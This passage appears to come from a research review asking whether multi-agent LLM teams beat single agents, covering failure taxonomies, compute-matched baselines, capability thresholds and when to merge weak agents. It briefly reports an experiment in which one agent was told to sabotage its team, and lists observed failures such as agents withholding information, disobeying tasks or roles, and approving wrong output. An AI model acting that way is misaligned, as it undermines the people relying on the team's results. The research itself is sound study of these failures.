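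Naming the expert raised the score by 7 to 12 points on four benchmarks, and on each of them the team then beat its best member. However, the researchers used the known answers to choose the expert for each question, which a real team could not do. The result still helps separate two causes of the loss, failing to identify the right member and failing to defer to that member. On GPQA, SimpleQA and MATH-500, naming the expert closed more than half of the gap to the last column, so the teams had mainly failed to identify the right member. On MMLU Pro and HLE, most of the gap remained, which points to a failure to defer. Pappu and colleagues' conclusion that deference is the main problem fits the Moon exercise better than the benchmarks.

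### When weak members are harmless or useful

The agents' tendency to compromise also limits the harm a bad agent can do. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, and the team's error hardly increased. None of the other agents had special information in that test, so the result doesn't show that a team can protect an expert's answer from a saboteur.

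A model that is weaker overall can still help a team if it is better at some kind of problem. In Rozza and colleagues' experiment, most of the team's gain over the best overall model came from school mathematics, where a generally weak model was the strongest of the nine. The weighted team beat the best overall model by about 20 points on those problems and roughly matched it where that model was dominant.

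Without such a strength, even a slightly weaker model can lower accuracy. Li and colleagues had Qwen2 7B combine 30 of its own answers to general-knowledge questions, then added answers from a second model. Accuracy rose by around 2% when the second model was about equally able, but fell by more than 1.5% when it was five points weaker. Qwen2 7B evidently couldn't discard all the worse answers.

The most favourable evidence comes from Ferreira and colleagues' teams of weak and middling models. In 19 cases on two knowledge benchmarks, a debating team beat its best member by at least 10 points. Majority votes by the same models did even better in those cases, beating the best member by 16.4 points on average. But each vote used nine answers, while the best member gave only one. Across the researchers' 23 models, using nine answers from a single model raised accuracy by 7 to 8 points on the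 same benchmarks. The 19 cases are also the most successful ones. Mixing the models probably helped these teams, but by much less than 16 points.

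## Whether the limit lies in the agents or in dividing the work

Strengthening a weak agent helps only if that agent is the reason the pipeline falls short. The main rival explanation is that the problem lies in how the work is divided. The planner may have divided the task badly, information may get lost between agents, or the result may go unchecked. A better agent in the weakest role would then still work from a bad assignment or an incomplete message, and extra attempts in that role would not fix the underlying problem. If this explanation is right, a single agent doing the whole job should often match the team.

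### Fourteen ways to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified the failures of seven popular multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT. They developed their categories by reading 150 records of runs, with good agreement between the human experts (kappa of 0.88). The full collection contains over 1,600 annotated records. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, lists each of the 14 failure modes' share and notes that the systems failed on 41 to 87% of their tasks.

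Cemri and colleagues sort the failure modes into three groups. System design accounts for 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3% and faulty checking for 23.5%. Judging by the group names, a stronger agent would fix few of these failures. The table instead sorts the same modes by their most likely remedy, which is a matter of judgement.

| Likely remedy | Failure modes | Share |
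|---|---|---|
| A stronger agent | repeating steps (15.7%), acting against its own reasoning (13.2%), disobeying the task (11.8%), approving wrong output (9.1%), drifting off the task (7.4%), disobeying its role (1.5%) | 58.7% |
| A better design | not knowing when to stop (12.4%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%), losing the conversation's history (2.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%) | 31.8% |
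| Better exchange between agents | not asking for clarification (6.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) | 9.6% |

Several failure modes could go in another row. An agent may repeat a step because it didn't notice that the step was done or because nobody told it so. A capable agent may also work out when to stop without instructions. But even in the system design group, about two thirds of the failures are repeated steps and disobeyed instructions, which a better model would probably reduce. The taxonomy therefore supports the rival explanation less than it appears to from its headings.

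More capable models may not fix the problem in the last row. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a test of eight models in which agents lost nothing by helping a teammate and were explicitly asked to help. Capability didn't predict how much the agents cooperated. Withholding is rare in Cemri and colleagues' records, though an annotator can easily miss something that an agent never wrote.

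The frequency of a failure mode also doesn't show how much harm it does. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the taxonomy to agents on newer models and compares failed runs with successful ones. Approving wrong output was the mode that best distinguished them. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it occurred in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. Part of this gap is to be expected, because a wrong final answer has usually been approved during the run.

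A missing check is a design fault, and designers can fix it without changing the worker agents. According to Meiklejohn, adding a step that checks the result against the task's overall goal improved success by 15.6%. That check is still only as good as the agent that performs it, so both explanations apply to checking.

### Agents that exchange information and fail to combine it

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed differences between agents. All agents in a team ran on the same model, with no assigned roles and equal shares of the data. They had to exchange messages or files until each could give the answer for the whole dataset. Some of the 30 tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, only require the agents to pool their parts. Others require neighbouring agents to communicate, and the hardest, such as sorting the whole list, may require every agent to hear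 from every other.

The researchers ran 1,620 experiments with teams of 2 to 100 agents. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%. When two agents shared the work, GPT-OSS-120B lost 15 to 49% of the success rate it had as a single agent with all the data. With 50 agents, it lost 80 to 100% on the two harder kinds of task.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to how agents combine information rather than how they exchange it. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.0% for partial correctness but only 62.0% for success, so the agents often came close without getting the answer right. Some of that gap may come from the scoring. A task counts as successful only when every agent submits the right answer, although a real team usually needs just one correct answer. If ten agents were each independently right 95% of the time, all ten would be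 right on only about 60% of tasks.

These teams had no weak member to strengthen, yet they did much worse than a single agent. This is the clearest evidence that dividing the work can itself limit performance. But the choice of model changed the success rate by a factor of 4.5, and Meiklejohn concludes from the same experiments that developers should fix the agents' reasoning before their coordination. If the agents have the pieces of an answer but can't combine them, it is sensible to give a stronger model to the agent that does the combining. The experiments didn't test this, because all the agents in a team shared a model.

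Coding agents show a similar loss. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

### What counts as a fair comparison

Teams usually use more computation than the single agents that researchers compare them with, and a single agent also improves when it can try several times. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proposes crediting a gain to a team's communication only if the team beats a single agent that used at least as much computation. Under this rule, communication has added nothing if a single agent does as well as the team with no more computation.

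Many of the gains reported in nine published studies disappeared when teams were compared with stronger baselines. Teams had beaten a single answer from one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they no longer won when the agent could sample several answers.

One of the nine studies shows how this happens. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate between five agents 71.5%, so debate seemed to add 4.5 points. But a majority vote on the five agents' answers before the debate, which takes less computation, was right 74.7% of the time. Likewise, we can't tell from WORC's scores whether AgentChain needs four agents, because the WORC paper did not test a single agent with the same budget.

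### Equal thinking on multi-hop questions

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with teams that had the same total number of tokens for reasoning. They tested four models on two sets of questions whose answers require several facts in succession. A single agent could use all the tokens on one line of thought, while the members of a team had to share them.

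They compared five team designs. In two, a planner splits the question into steps that workers take in order, or into sub-tasks that they do at the same time. In the other three, each worker gets the whole question. The workers either take roles such as solver and skeptic, debate one another, or answer separately and have a judge choose one answer. The table gives average accuracy over the four models and both sets of questions.

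| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Split into steps | Split into sub-tasks | Roles | Debate | Judge chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The researchers set aside the first row because 100 tokens leave almost no room to reason. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent led every team. At 10,000, the three designs that give each worker the whole question came within a point of it, but the two that split the question were still about three and four points behind. More computation offset the disadvantage of using several agents, but not that of splitting the question. This pattern fits the rival explanation well, although the designs also differ in other ways.

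The way tokens are counted probably favours the teams. On one of the two sets, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly twice as much visible reasoning in the team that worked in steps as it did alone. The limit also excludes prompts and messages, which take up more tokens in a team than with a single agent.

Tran and Kiela also examined the 124 questions that this Gemini model got right alone but wrong as a team. In 23 of them, fewer than a fifth, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but didn't reach the final output. In the other 101, no agent wrote it down. In most of these failures, the team explored more possibilities than the single agent and drifted away from the question.

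Conversely, the team correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong. On these, its wider search often found an answer that the single agent never considered. If a selector always chose whichever of the two was right, accuracy would rise from the single agent's 33.1% to 39.2%.

Tran and Kiela predicted from information theory that teams catch up only when a single agent can't make good use of the full text, because handovers can't add information about the answer. When they replaced 30% of the words in Qwen3-30B's input with random ones, the single agent still led, but at 70% the team that worked in steps was clearly better. Masking words had the same effect, but deleting them or adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead. Splitting the work seems to help when a single line of reasoning can no longer separate good information from bad, not merely when the input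 is long.

### What happens as the single agent improves

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared a single-agent design with four team designs on tasks that require planning and tools. They kept prompts, tools and computing budgets the same across 260 configurations on six benchmarks. A single agent's performance best predicted whether a team would help. When a single agent scored above about 45%, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result.

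A simple calculation shows why such a threshold can exist. Let p be the single agent's success rate. Suppose the team repairs a share a of the single agent's failures and spoils a share b of its successes. The team's success rate then differs from the single agent's by

(1 − p) × a − p × b,

which is positive only when p is below a/(a + b). Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the same condition for a round of debate. A threshold of 45% means that b is 1.22 times a, so a team that repairs 20% of failures spoils about 24% of successes. It would gain 11 points over an agent that succeeds 20% of the time and lose 16 points to one that succeeds 80% of the time. Better agents leave fewer failures to repair and more successes to spoil. In practice a and b will also vary with the task and the model.

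The threshold correctly predicted the team's effect in 94% of configurations on two further benchmarks, both testing work with software. Kim and colleagues still call it a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law. Their full statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in results on data not used to fit it.

The rule had less support when tested on customer service. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports that a single agent was the better choice at every level of ability tested, including below 45%. The user in these tasks supplies information a little at a time, so a planner can't divide the job in advance. However, only two of the tested settings were clearly below the threshold, and changing the model that played the user turned one tie into a 10-point lead for the multi-agent team.

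If the threshold holds for question answering, it counts against AgentChain, because a single model using chain of thought already scored above 45% on all six benchmarks in the WORC experiments. But those benchmarks involve no tools, unlike the tasks from which Kim and colleagues derived the threshold.

The 2025 preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* includes a small test of mixed teams on a web research benchmark. Teams with a lead agent scored 12.6 points lower on average when they mixed strong and weak models than when every member used the strong model. Without a lead agent, mixed teams scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model. Weak members therefore still mattered in teams with a lead agent, whatever the losses from dividing the work.

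### Teams that a program designs

These teams may have been badly designed. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods that let a program design the team. A majority vote over five answers from one model usually matched or beat the resulting teams on science questions, software repairs and web research, often for less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, where teams using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained significantly.

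This is partly because many of the roles did the same work under different names, and many teams amounted to asking one model several times. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that voting with GPT-5 reliably beat the most elaborate GPT-4o teams and used less than half as many tokens. A developer with a team of weak agents may gain more by switching to one better agent than by reorganising the team.

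### A planner that a stronger model hardly needs

Even a sensible division of work can lose its value when the model improves. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave agents 729 office tasks, such as ordering equipment or updating records, on three business platforms. They compared a single agent against a planner and worker pair that used the same model and tools.

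With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair completed 74.8% of the tasks and the single agent 72.7%, but the pair cost 43% more. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, the pair completed 78.8% and the single agent 78.7%, and the pair still cost more. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so even the difference with Sonnet could be due to chance.

The pair did best on ERPNext, a platform for managing a company's stock, orders and accounts, where with Sonnet it scored 6.8 points higher than the single agent. It solved 24 tasks that the single agent failed, 13 of them labelled hard, and must have failed about ten that the single agent solved. The planner often helped by inspecting the system before either agent changed a record. In some cases it found that a field's name meant the opposite of its label. Opus seems to do more of this checking without a separate planner.

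In the same experiments, switching models was a cheaper way to improve results than adding a planner. A single agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.5% at $0.09 per task, while the pair on Sonnet scored 74.8% at $0.80.

### What a team can do that one agent can't

Most of these tests leave out the three main reasons for using a team of agents. Agents can work at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest part instead of for each part in turn. Each agent can also keep its own context, the text a model works from. Finally, a team can divide up tasks that involve more text than one model can take in.

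*Silo-Bench* is compatible with the last point. Its single agent could read all the data, so the comparison measures how much performance drops when work is divided unnecessarily. If a task is too large for any single model, a team that sometimes succeeds is better than an agent that can't attempt it. Success on the simple pooling tasks stayed above 40% even with 100 agents.

Anthropic's advice on its programming tool, Claude Code, relies mainly on the argument about context. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) explains that in a long session every file and every abandoned idea stays in the main agent's context, which slows its replies and raises the cost. If a developer building a new feature needs to know how an existing service handles logins, a sub-agent can read the relevant files and return only the answer, while the main agent builds the feature.

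Anthropic's documentation for the tool also lists limiting which tools an agent may use, reusing it in several projects, giving it instructions for a particular field, and running it on a cheaper model as further reasons to create a separate agent. There is little reason to keep an agent separate, rather than merge it with its neighbour, if it keeps nothing out of the neighbour's context, needs no special restrictions and runs on the same model.

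AgentChain's four workers mostly fail this test. They use the same model and no tools, and a school mathematics problem is only a few sentences long. The only remaining reason to divide the work is that each worker has specialised instructions, but one agent could follow those in order. LongBench is the most likely exception, because its documents are long and the later workers do not read them.

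Jwalapuram and colleagues measured a case in which a team was worth having. They designed the task to suit a team and tested it on 588 problems. Each problem gives a month of share prices for several companies and a list of investors' purchases and sales. The answer is the investor who could reach a given profit first or last. The prices take up a lot of text, and the calculation for one investor doesn't depend on the others.

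In the researchers' hand-designed team, one agent works out what the problem asks. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant prices and a third calculates from those prices alone. An ordinary program processes the investors in parallel and compares the results. This team balanced accuracy and cost better than either the five-answer vote or the automatic teams. Some of the gain may come from the program, which coordinates the work and makes the final comparison without error. A single agent with the same program would be a useful control.

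GPT-4o was the only model on which the well-designed team lost its advantage. The researchers attribute this to the model's limited reasoning. The work was divided the same way as before, so the agents were the limit in this case.

### Removing, merging or strengthening a weak agent

Besides giving a weak agent extra attempts, a developer can therefore remove it and pass its input straight to the next agent, or merge the two jobs so that one agent does both. Removal makes sense when the weak agent adds nothing of its own. If it has tools or information that no other agent has, like the web searcher in Żywot and colleagues' team, merging is safer because the remaining agent can take those over.

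Merging agents also removes a handover. If AgentChain's second and third workers became one agent, the agent that chooses the line of reasoning would receive the original problem. Bu and colleagues' experiments suggest that this could prevent many errors from surviving. However, the merged agent would have a longer set of instructions and may fail to follow some of them.

The earlier example shows how good a merged agent has to be. The weak agent succeeds 70% of the time and its successor 95%, so under the product model both succeed 66.5% of the time. One extra attempt for the weak agent raises this to 78.5% with a selector that is right four times out of five, and to 86.5% with a perfect one. A merged agent that makes one attempt must beat those figures. If it makes fewer calls than the pair, it can use the remaining calls for extra attempts.

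To decide between the options, a developer could run four versions on the same model and the same problems:

- the full pipeline, with extra attempts for the weak agent
- the pipeline without the weak agent
- the pipeline with the weak agent merged into the next one
- a single agent that does the whole job.

All four should have the same total token budget, including the tokens that selectors use. The shorter versions would use the tokens they save for further attempts. The developer should identify the weak agent on separate problems, so that an unlucky sample doesn't affect the result.

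If the full pipeline performs best, the agent's job is worth keeping separate and the extra attempts are worthwhile. If the merged version performs best, the handover probably did more harm than the agent's own weakness. If the single agent performs best, the task didn't need dividing.

The test has to be fairly large because the differences may be small. WORC's lead over an even split of attempts was 2.2 points. If the results of two versions differ on a tenth of the problems, the test needs about 1,600 problems to detect a 2.2-point difference four times out of five.
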